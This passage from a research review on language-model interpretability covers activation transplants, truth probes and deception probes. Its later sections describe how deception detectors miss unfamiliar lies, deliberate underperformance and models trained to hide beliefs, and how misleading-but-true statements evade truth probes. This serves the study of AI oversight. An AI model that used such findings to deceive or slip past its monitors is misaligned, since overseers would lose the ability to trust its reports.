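where $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ is the tag. If so, subtracting the average state of the first country from that of the second cancels out the countries and leaves only the difference between the tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples in LLaMA-30B, an early open model, and used it to exchange the tags without touching the countries. They did the same for the names. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the text:

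| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Use random vectors of the same length instead | 97–98% | 100% |

After one exchange, the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. After both exchanges, the tags match again and the model gives its original answers again. A tag's effect depends on which other state has the matching tag, and the tag itself contains no information about Thailand.

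The tags themselves transfer fairly well between tasks. In prompts about three people, the model was right 88 percent of the time with tags estimated from the same task and 71 percent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 33 percent for guessing. With tags from short biographies, it was right only 47 percent of the time. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

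### A pointer moved into another story

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks. A simplified pair looks like this:

| | First event | Second event | What does Carla believe the cup contains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source story | Carla fills a cup with tea | Bob fills a bottle with water | Tea |
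| Target story | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with coffee | Coffee |

A researcher can copy the state at the prompt's last token from the source into the target. If that state contains the answer, the model should now say "tea". If it contains something like "the first drink", the model should say "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying the state at any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying it after layer 56 produced "tea". Prakash and colleagues tested 80 such pairs, all of which the model answered correctly without intervention.

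They call the mechanism a lookback. As the network processes the story, it stores a mark for "first drink", called the address, next to the word "tea", which is the payload. When it processes the question, it places a matching mark, the pointer, at the end of the prompt. Attention then compares the pointer with the addresses and retrieves the payload from the one that matches. In this model, that happens between layers 52 and 56.

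As with Kaplan's character, the state transplanted at layer 40 kept the same rule for picking out a referent, but the new prompt supplied the referent. A researcher who looked only for "tea" would have counted the transplant as a failure, and one who saw "beer" might have concluded that the state represented beer, although the source story doesn't mention beer.

### Several pointers in one state

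A state can also contain pointers of different kinds that agree in the source prompt and come apart in the target. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of prompts to separate them:

| | Source prompt | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | Joe loves ale | Ann loves ale |
| Second clause | Ann loves pie | Joe loves jam |
| Third clause | Pete loves jam | Pete loves pie |
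| Fourth clause | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Ann love? | What does Tim love? |

In the source, the pointers "what the second person loves", "what Ann loves" and "the word 'pie' in this prompt" all lead to pie. In the target, they lead to jam, ale and pie respectively, so the answer after the transplant shows which pointer the model used.

With 20 clauses, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position when the copied state pointed to the first or last clause. For clauses in the middle, position explained only about 20 percent of the answers, and the other two pointers mattered more. A formula combining all three pointers predicted the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming every answer was equally likely.

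Every clause in a two-clause prompt is either the first or the last. This may be why earlier studies, which often used two or three clauses, found mainly the positional pointer. A researcher could run hundreds of transplants with such short prompts, always find that the state means "the second one", and still be wrong about what the same kind of state does in a longer text.

### Effects that the intervention creates

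Instead of copying a whole state, researchers often copy only its value along one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length one, $h_A$ the source state and $h_B$ the target state, the new state is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this can mislead. Take a state with two numbers. The first is 1 if a sentence names Mary before John and −1 if it names John first, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second would affect the answer, but it is 0 in every normal run. The two possible states are therefore $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Now copy the value along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the first state into the second:

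$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\tfrac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The second number is now 1, and the answer changes. Copying only the first number would not have changed the answer, because that number doesn't affect the output. Copying only the second number, or the whole state, would not have changed it either, because the second number is 0 in both states. The direction $v$ combines a number that varies with the input and a number that affects the output, although the two are not connected in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

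They found a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. They used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to find directions that seemed to carry the order of the names, one inside the MLP at layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. They then repeated each transplant with only the part of the direction that later computation can read, and with the entire activation:

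| What they copied | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Entire residual stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100 percent means that the model scored the wrong name higher on average. The MLP direction lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that later computation doesn't use, as expected if the effect relied on a dormant pathway. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction shows little about what the MLP had learned.

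The residual stream direction is their success case because it kept most of its effect in every version of the test. The only components whose output along this direction differed between the two name orders were the attention heads that earlier work had identified as the source of name-order information. Here the transplant changed something that the network itself produces and later uses.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling any of this an illusion. They argued that a good distributed representation will often include parts that don't affect the output, because the activations vary in those parts too. Their example is a network whose hidden state for an input $x$ is $(x, 0, x)$ and whose output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, so $(0, 0, 1)$ should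 be a genuine direction. Copying along it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5. The part of that direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and copying along that part gives only 1.8. The test therefore appears to reject a genuine direction.

The figure of 1.8 comes from using the shortened vector without rescaling it. If the readable part is rescaled to length one, it gives 5 after all, but the same is true of the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider misleading, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, which supports the reply's conclusion that the test isn't reliable by itself.

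Wu and colleagues also considered a 4.2 percent reversal rate a failure to find anything, since they routinely see much higher rates and reached about 85 percent in another study. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components normally contribute to an answer, so changing one may shift the probabilities without reversing the answer. Wu and colleagues' objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, is harder to dismiss. A direction fitted that way may only produce the source's answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts.

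Both sides accept that the MLP direction influences the output. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model, but it doesn't show that the model was using the direction to represent the order of the names before anyone intervened.

### States the network never reaches by itself

The state $(0, 1)$ in the example with Mary and John never occurs in a normal run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that interventions commonly produce such unnatural states. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disk of radius 1. Both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ lie on its edge, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disk, 1.41 from the centre. The researchers found that three popular intervention methods moved language models' states away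 from their natural distribution, including the exchange of binding tags, which they replicated. They stress that this doesn't make the original conclusions wrong.

The departure is often harmless, for instance if it affects only numbers that no later computation reads. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show when it isn't. Its natural states for class A are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and those for class B are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. One of its hidden units computes

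$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

which is 0 for all four. Now add the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the first B state. The result is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the unit's value rises to 0.5. The network answers A, as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that is silent for every natural A.

If the researcher moves the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the network no longer answers A. That point is the average of the two natural A states. So averaging real activations, as researchers do to build function vectors, can also produce a state that the network doesn't treat like any of the originals.

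This kind of effect may change with the context. In an extended version of the network, another number represents the surrounding context. When that number is below 0.75, the altered network answers A. At 0.9, the unaltered network would answer B, but the altered one answers C, which nobody intended. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this.

Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to distributed alignment search to keep altered states close to natural ones with the intended content. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without making the transplants less accurate. In their artificial tasks, directions that moved states further from natural ones during training also worked less well on new classes. They caution that staying close to natural states lowers the risk of activating silent units but doesn't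 remove it.

### A receiver with a different code

Two models can arrange the same information differently, so a state from one may need translating before the other can use it. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, trained a linear map from the states of Pythia-160M to those of Pythia-410M, a larger model that splits text into the same tokens. The translated states closely matched the larger model's own states in direction, with an average cosine of about 0.97, but not in length. Zhang and Xin then inserted the translated states about two-thirds of the way through the larger model while it answered 396 questions that each required combining several facts.

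| States in the larger model | Outputs containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| Its own, untouched | 8.8% |
| Its own, taken out and put back | 8.8% |
| Its own, with a small amount of the translated state added | 9.3% |
| Translated | 0.25% |
| Translated and rescaled to the normal length | 0.76% |
| Translated from a different question | 0.5% |
| Random, with the normal length | 0% |

The slight gain in the third row could be due to chance. The translated states were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length raised the number of right answers only from one to three, compared with 35 without intervention. States from the right question did barely better than states from the wrong one, so there is no sign that the larger model used anything specific to the question.

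A cosine of 0.97 also allows more error than it seems to. It corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees, which puts a vector about 17 units from where it should be at the normal activation length in the larger model, 68.7. If the states for two different answers are closer together than that, the translation could match well on average and still lose the difference between them.

The study gives stronger evidence that replacing states did damage than that the translated states contained nothing useful. The larger model already had the full prompt, so the smaller model could add little information. Text written by the smaller model didn't help either; with that text, 8.3 percent of answers were correct.

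Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, obtained much better results in a game where the receiver lacked information that the sender had. The sender read a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and the receiver saw only the question of which country Alice was in. Both were copies of the same Llama model. At layer 26, Ramesh and Li replaced the receiver's last-token state with the sender's. Accuracy rose from 0 to 78 percent in a 3-billion-parameter model and from 2 to 83 percent in an 8-billion-parameter model. Sending a written message instead gave 69 and 77 percent, and giving one model both texts gave 84 and 86 percent.

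Several differences could explain the contrast. The copies of Llama had identical weights, so no translation between them was necessary. The receiver kept its own states at every token except the last, whereas Zhang and Xin replaced states throughout the prompt. Most importantly, the sender had information that the receiver needed. Ramesh and Li tried many combinations of layers on these same games before settling on layer 26, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The result also doesn't show what form the information took. At such a late layer, the state may just have made "Greece" a likely next word. One could test this by inserting the same state after a question about the local language and checking whether the model answers "Greek".

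Ramesh and Li also sent states between different models that had both read the same question. Sending them from the smaller Llama to the larger worked without any translation, though the gain on school mathematics, from 60 to 64 percent, was within the margin of error. Adding a learned linear map raised scores on four of seven benchmarks and lowered them on three. Results were also mixed between model families. A state from Qwen-2.5-1.5B raised Gemma-2-2B's mathematics score from 45 to 55 percent but lowered its score for writing accurate biographies from 83 to 73. Different models can evidently make some use of each other's states, but this isn't guaranteed for a given pair and task. The same problem arises when one model is given another's activations to describe in words.

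### Which controls help

Tests that compare sources with the same answer or the same computation can rule out some simple explanations. The problems described here need further controls:

| Possible problem | Control | Result that would support the original interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The state is a pointer | Choose prompts in which the content and each possible pointer lead to different words | The model gives the word that the content predicts, and none of the others |
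| The effect comes from a dormant pathway | Copy only the readable part of the direction, copy the whole activation, and check which components write to the direction in normal runs | The effect remains, and the network itself varies the direction with the content |
| The altered state is unnatural | Compare it with natural states, look for units that are active only after the intervention, and repeat the test in other contexts | No such units appear, and the effect is stable |
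| The receiver uses a different code | Put the receiver's own state back, insert translated states from the wrong example, and choose a task in which the receiver lacks the information | Putting its own state back changes nothing, and only the right example helps |

### When a transplant has no effect

A pointer has no visible effect if the thing it points to is missing from the new prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source prompt so that its right answer was a word absent from the target prompt, such as "cod". The model didn't say "cod" when they copied the state from just before it had retrieved its answer, but it did when they copied the state from one layer later. So the model could give an answer that its prompt didn't contain, and the earlier state must have held a pointer to something missing from the target prompt.

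A transplant can also fail because it moves only half of a pair. Some of Prakash and colleagues' stories state whether one character can see what the other does. The researchers took states from a story in which the character can see, copied them into a story in which the character can't, and checked whether the model stopped answering "unknown". Copying the states at the sentence about seeing worked from layer 10 to layer 23. Copying the states at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither transplant worked alone, but copying both sets together did. One set probably contained the address and the other the pointer, and the two had to match. Testing the sets separately at layer 27 would have shown no trace of the information in either.

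Finally, the change to the activation may be too small to have a visible effect. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the states of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 even steps. For unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed almost the same at first, changed abruptly partway, and then stayed almost the same again. The abrupt change was sharper in larger models and in models with more training. An added vector that moves a state most of the way to this change can therefore look as ineffective as one with no relevant content. Before treating a null result as evidence that a vector has no relevant content, a researcher should increase its strength in steps, while checking that the stronger versions don't push the network into unnatural states.

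## Probes for truth and deception tested across contexts

In a transplant, a researcher changes the network's run and watches what the network does next. With a probe, the researcher leaves the run unchanged and applies the same formula to activations from different contexts. If that formula separates true statements from false ones in lists of facts, long conversations and attempted lies, then something in the activations is stable across those contexts, at least for someone reading them from outside the network.

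### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, a researcher collects statements with known truth values, runs each one through the model, and saves an activation $h$ from one layer. The probe turns this vector into a probability that the statement is true:

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The model's own weights don't change. The logit is $w \cdot h + b$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a logit of 2 gives about 88 percent.

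After training, $w$ and $b$ stay fixed. Someone who applies the probe to a new kind of text assumes that truth still moves activations in the direction $w$ and that nothing else about the text does. Suppose true statements originally have a logit of 2 and false ones −2. If a new context adds 3 to every logit, the probe classifies every statement as true, but true statements still score higher, so a different threshold would separate them from false ones. If the context instead swaps the two original values, the probe is wrong every time.

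AUROC, a common measure, does not depend on the threshold. For a truth probe, it is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. For a lie detector, it is the probability that a lie scores higher than an honest answer. A perfect AUROC is 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is mostly backwards. In the example, the added 3 leaves the AUROC at 1, while the swap reduces it to 0.

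### Early probes and negated statements

Burns and colleagues (2022) found truth-like directions without labels, partly by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add to one. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on labelled statements. These results raised hopes that activations would reveal when a model says something it represents as false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both approaches in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". For instance, probes that worked on statements like "Berlin is the capital of Germany" failed on statements like "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), this happened even when the training data included negated statements.

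Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that consistency isn't enough to show that a probe tracks truth. A probe that tracked whether most people believe a statement would also give opposite labels to a statement and its negation.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations by showing that true and false statements separate in a two-dimensional subspace, not along a single line. For example, suppose that truth adds $s(1, 1)$ to the activation of an ordinary statement and $s(1, -1)$ to that of a negated one, where $s$ is 1 for true and −1 for false. A probe with $w = (1, 1)$ scores ordinary statements $2s$ and negated ones 0, while a probe with $w = (1, 0)$ scores both $s$. Both probes classify every ordinary statement correctly, so tests without negations can't show which one will generalise. The paper's classifier, built on this idea, reached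 94 percent accuracy on simple statements.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suggested that whether a probe handles negation depends more on the model than on the probe. Either way, Levinstein and Herrmann's result doesn't show that models lack a general truth direction. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested probes on conversations and found that they transferred well between short ones that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

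### Following a truth direction through a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues measured how a truth direction behaves as a conversation goes on, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a probe couldn't succeed by favouring one word. They gave the model each question once with each answer and recorded its activation while it processed "Yes" or "No". This shows how the model represents even answers it would never give itself.

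They trained the probe on 90 percent of the general questions and kept the rest for testing. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's logit for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, the margin score is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

Here is how the score might change for two invented questions about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions:

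| Question | When asked | Logit of factual answer | Logit of other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do chakras show up on X-rays? (No) | Before a conversation | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Is the idea of chakras over 100 years old? (Yes) | Before a conversation | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Do chakras show up on X-rays? (No) | After it | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Is the idea of chakras over 100 years old? (Yes) | After it | 1 | 2 | −1 |

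The margin falls from 7 to −4, so the probe now scores the wrong answers higher than the right ones overall. A uniform drop in the logits can't explain this, because it would leave the margin unchanged.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model it was "opposite day" and instructed it to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two example exchanges followed, including the claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin for general facts shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A similar direction for ethical questions also reversed.

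This could mean that the probe had learned which answer the model should give, not which one is factual. These are normally the same, but they differ on opposite day. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the factual answer as factual. This training required a direction that still identified factual answers when the instruction reversed the expected ones.

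They then replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. General facts kept a positive margin in both, but the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's own answers showed a similar pattern:

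| Percentage of factual answers | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The general facts appear stable partly because the researchers chose the layer where the probe did best on such questions, including within these conversations. But the order of the results was the same in every layer where they could decode factuality reliably. The consciousness result also depends on counting "no" as the factual answer when someone asks the model whether it has conscious experiences, which is more open to dispute than the answers to the chakra questions.

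Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the results were similar when the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. Stories had much less effect. After Gemma apparently wrote a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story's subject hardly changed. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect. The reversals also appeared in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, but the 4-billion version changed little.

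### Belief, role or something else

The conversation may have changed what the model believes about chakras, or the model may be playing a character who believes in them. The probe may also have been tracking something that usually accompanies belief all along, such as the answer that best fits the conversation so far, rather than belief itself. Training the probe on opposite-day prompts removes one such confound, but a long conversation can produce others.

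Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation. They tested a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as Gemma switched sides. A lasting change of belief wouldn't cause these reversals. But role-play is also compatible with a probe that doesn't track belief. If the probe registers what the current character would say, it should reverse whenever the character changes, even if the activations still contain the model's original information about the topic.

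A researcher could look for that information by training a probe on many different role-play conversations, again labelling answers by whether they are factually correct, and testing it on the chakra conversation. If the probe still separated right from wrong answers there, the model would have kept the information. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the researcher might have found the wrong direction.

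Another test is to tell the model to stop roleplaying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Google's Gemini models fictional identities, then wrote, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" Gemini almost always dropped the character. But when the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They concluded that the plain statement had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. That wouldn't be unreasonable, since a model has few other clues to its identity.

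Lampinen and colleagues tried something similar. They added an exchange in which the model was told it was under evaluation and then criticised its own claims about chakras. The margin moved much of the way back but stayed negative. This doesn't settle the question, because the added text also gave the model a new role as a critic.

A researcher could also check how far the change spreads by asking the model, in the middle of the chakra conversation, to write the answer key for a physics exam. If the model now believed in chakra energy, some of its answers should change, whereas they needn't if it were only playing a character who believes in it. The drop in accuracy about the model's identity shows that the conversation affected more than chakras, but a model playing a god would also give different answers about itself.

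Treating the direction as a belief requires evidence that the model uses it. Lampinen and colleagues recorded activations after the model had received an answer, so their main results can't show whether the direction influenced what the model said.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

Researchers can train a deception probe by running a model on similar material with instructions to be honest and with instructions to deceive, then training a classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research did this in 2025 and reported catching at least 96 percent of deceptive responses with a threshold meant to flag only 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found that the 2025 paper described a threshold based on whole responses, but the released code used scores for individual tokens.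 When they set the threshold as described, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive responses in the role-play dataset.

A warning system also has to catch kinds of deception that its designers didn't anticipate, and three groups of researchers tested this in different ways. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play and tested it on two sets of lies about insider trading and on deliberate underperformance. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several types of truth, such as definitions, facts and logic, and tested them on answers that a model had changed to agree with a user. Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies from models they had trained to hide something, such as the model's assumption that the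 user was a woman.

| Probe | AUROC on data like the training data | AUROC on other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Yoo and Skapars, role-play | 0.87–0.95 (separate probes trained on each test set) | 0.61–0.87 |
| Ying and colleagues, types of truth | Above 0.95 | About 0.55 |
| Cooney and colleagues, version of the Apollo probe | 0.91 (prompted lies) | 0.75 |
| Cooney and colleagues, probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.87 (prompted lies) | 0.75 |

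*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 0.57 to 0.72 for five deception probes on unfamiliar data. With thresholds that flagged 1 percent of honest responses, the probes caught 2 to 8 percent of deceptive ones.

Activations can contain the relevant information even when a probe transfers poorly. Yoo and Skapars found the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Using labelled examples from the new datasets, they selected 8 to 15 of these directions, and probes restricted to them did nearly as well as probes trained directly on the new lies. The ordinary probe had relied on directions specific to role-play. When they instead chose directions without the new labels, by asking a language model which ones described something general, the score on one insider-trading dataset rose from 0.71 to 0.88. For deliberate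 underperformance, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.66.

Ying and colleagues similarly found that a probe trained on all their datasets at once did well on all of them. But its training data included every kind of lie in the test, so this doesn't show that it would catch a new kind. They also found a way to predict when a probe will transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, even if activations hardly vary along it. Their version weights the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

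$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The probes $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the test data have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, their weighted cosine is $(100 - 1)/(100 + 1) \approx 0.98$, and the two probes will rank most inputs nearly the same way. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. Transfer also depended on how the model was trained. On answers changed to please a user, truth probes scored 0.74 in the base version of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

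Part of the failure on trained lies comes from the threshold. On the models that Cooney and colleagues trained, their version of the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. But its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) was only 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A threshold chosen on ordinary responses no longer fell between the two groups.

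### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

A probe can also succeed by responding to wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset in which a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. A standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A rule that flagged any denial of knowledge would have scored 0.916, because 125 of the 139 lies were denials.

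To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. Directions obtained by having the model play deceptive and honest characters separated the two no better than random directions did. They then built a different direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. It separated lies from honest denials in two of four models and narrowly in a third. This direction is probably better described as tracking whether the model knows the answer than whether it intends to deceive. It can help expose false denials of knowledge, but there is no reason to expect it to detect a lie about, say, an insider trade.

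In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A truth probe could classify every such statement correctly and still miss the deception.

### The shortage of reliable examples

All of these scores depend on labels of which responses are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough trustworthy labels for strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

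Misleading behaviour can be instinctive, as when an opossum plays dead, or it can depend on what the audience will think, as when a poker player bluffs. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice might be more like the opossum. To tell the difference, a researcher has to change what the model's audience knows and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Role-play creates another ambiguity. In one test, Gemini played a secret service agent lying to the president about a security breach, and its reply described the agent snapping to attention. If the model was writing fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes, as one seems to have done by telling Gemini that it was Qwen. If so, it is a mistake to label the model's answer a lie because it gave a different answer elsewhere.

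Even a simpler definition of lying, as saying what one believes to be false, requires evidence about belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that gathering this evidence is partly circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection. To address this, they trained 13 models that reason in writing before answering and discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They then checked whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, a model that assumes the user is a woman should choose feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French. The version based on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved according to its assumption about gender in 78 percent of such cases.

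This is better evidence than a model's answer to a direct question. But it favours detectors that read the written reasoning, and one such detector, a language model, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. As Smith and colleagues note, it also excludes deception that a model doesn't put into words, which may become more common as models become more capable.

Wrong labels can have a large effect on scores. Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck a published set of lies about hazardous topics, and it disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34 percent of the cases labelled as lies. Suppose that all of those responses were actually honest and that the other labels were right. A perfect detector would then have an AUROC of only

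$$0.66 \times 1 + 0.34 \times 0.5 = 0.83,$$

because it could do no better than chance at ranking one honest response above another. A score of 0.83 could therefore come from a perfect detector with bad labels or from a weaker detector with good ones.

### Reading a direction and steering with it

Better labels would only improve how well a probe reads the activations. To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers can add it to the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

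Lampinen and colleagues tested a direction taken from the token just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, adding the direction to Gemma's activations made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After a conversation about chakras, adding it made the model more likely to answer "no". For questions about consciousness, the effect was similar before and after the conversation, so a researcher who had tested only those questions might have thought the direction had the same effect in any context.

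Ying and colleagues found that their most general truth direction detected falsehoods well across subjects, but steering a smaller Llama model with it on factual questions lowered the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.07 on average. Steering with directions specific to one subject raised it by 0.05. Both effects are small. The general direction may be a mixture of several narrower ones, only some of which the model uses to answer factual questions.

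Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied a distinction from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after they have sold the shares and made the loss final. Walsh and Barkett compared 756 pairs of prompts in Gemma 3 4B that described gains and losses either as realized, meaning final, or as still on paper. They took the average difference between activations at layer 18:

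$$v = \mu_{\text{realized}} - \mu_{\text{paper}}.$$

This direction also separated realized from paper outcomes in new prompts, including 40 pairs that another model wrote, though less clearly when the prompt asked for a decision about risk. The researchers then added the direction to Gemma's activations while it chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed toward "realized" and by 12 francs when they pushed toward "paper", whereas opposite interventions should have moved the bets in opposite directions if the direction controlled risk-taking. The median change was zero in every case.

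The result doesn't prove that Gemma ignores the distinction, because the steering may have been too weak, or in the wrong place, to reveal an effect on bets. The same kind of steering had little effect even when the researchers asked the model to label each outcome as realized or paper. The share it labeled realized rose from 14 to 20 percent with steering in one direction and fell to 12 percent in the other. In the betting test, the push toward "paper" also disrupted the format of the replies, and 222 of 648 weren't the two whole numbers the prompt asked for.

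Sparse autoencoders provide many more directions, each with a label in words. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested such features in Llama 3.1 8B. One feature labelled as coffee responded to the topic in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But a feature in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. The feature seems to have represented the letters "coff" in both contexts, so its label was wrong but its meaning hadn't changed. Another feature, labelled as drinks such as wine and coffee, did not respond to "coffee" alone but did respond to "cup of poison".

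Steering could also depend on strength in unexpected ways. After "My favorite sport is", the unmodified model continued with baseball. Steering with a tennis feature changed this to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 but tea at strengths 6 and 8. Ronge and colleagues chose examples to show that such failures are easy to find, so their results don't show how common the failures are. They also didn't compare the features with random directions, so it's unclear whether any small disturbance might have changed baseball to soccer. The tennis feature may also have been working at strength 1, making "tennis" more likely but not yet the most likely answer. Measuring the probability of "tennis" at each strength, for this feature and for random directions, would separate these explanations.

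## Language models that describe activations in words

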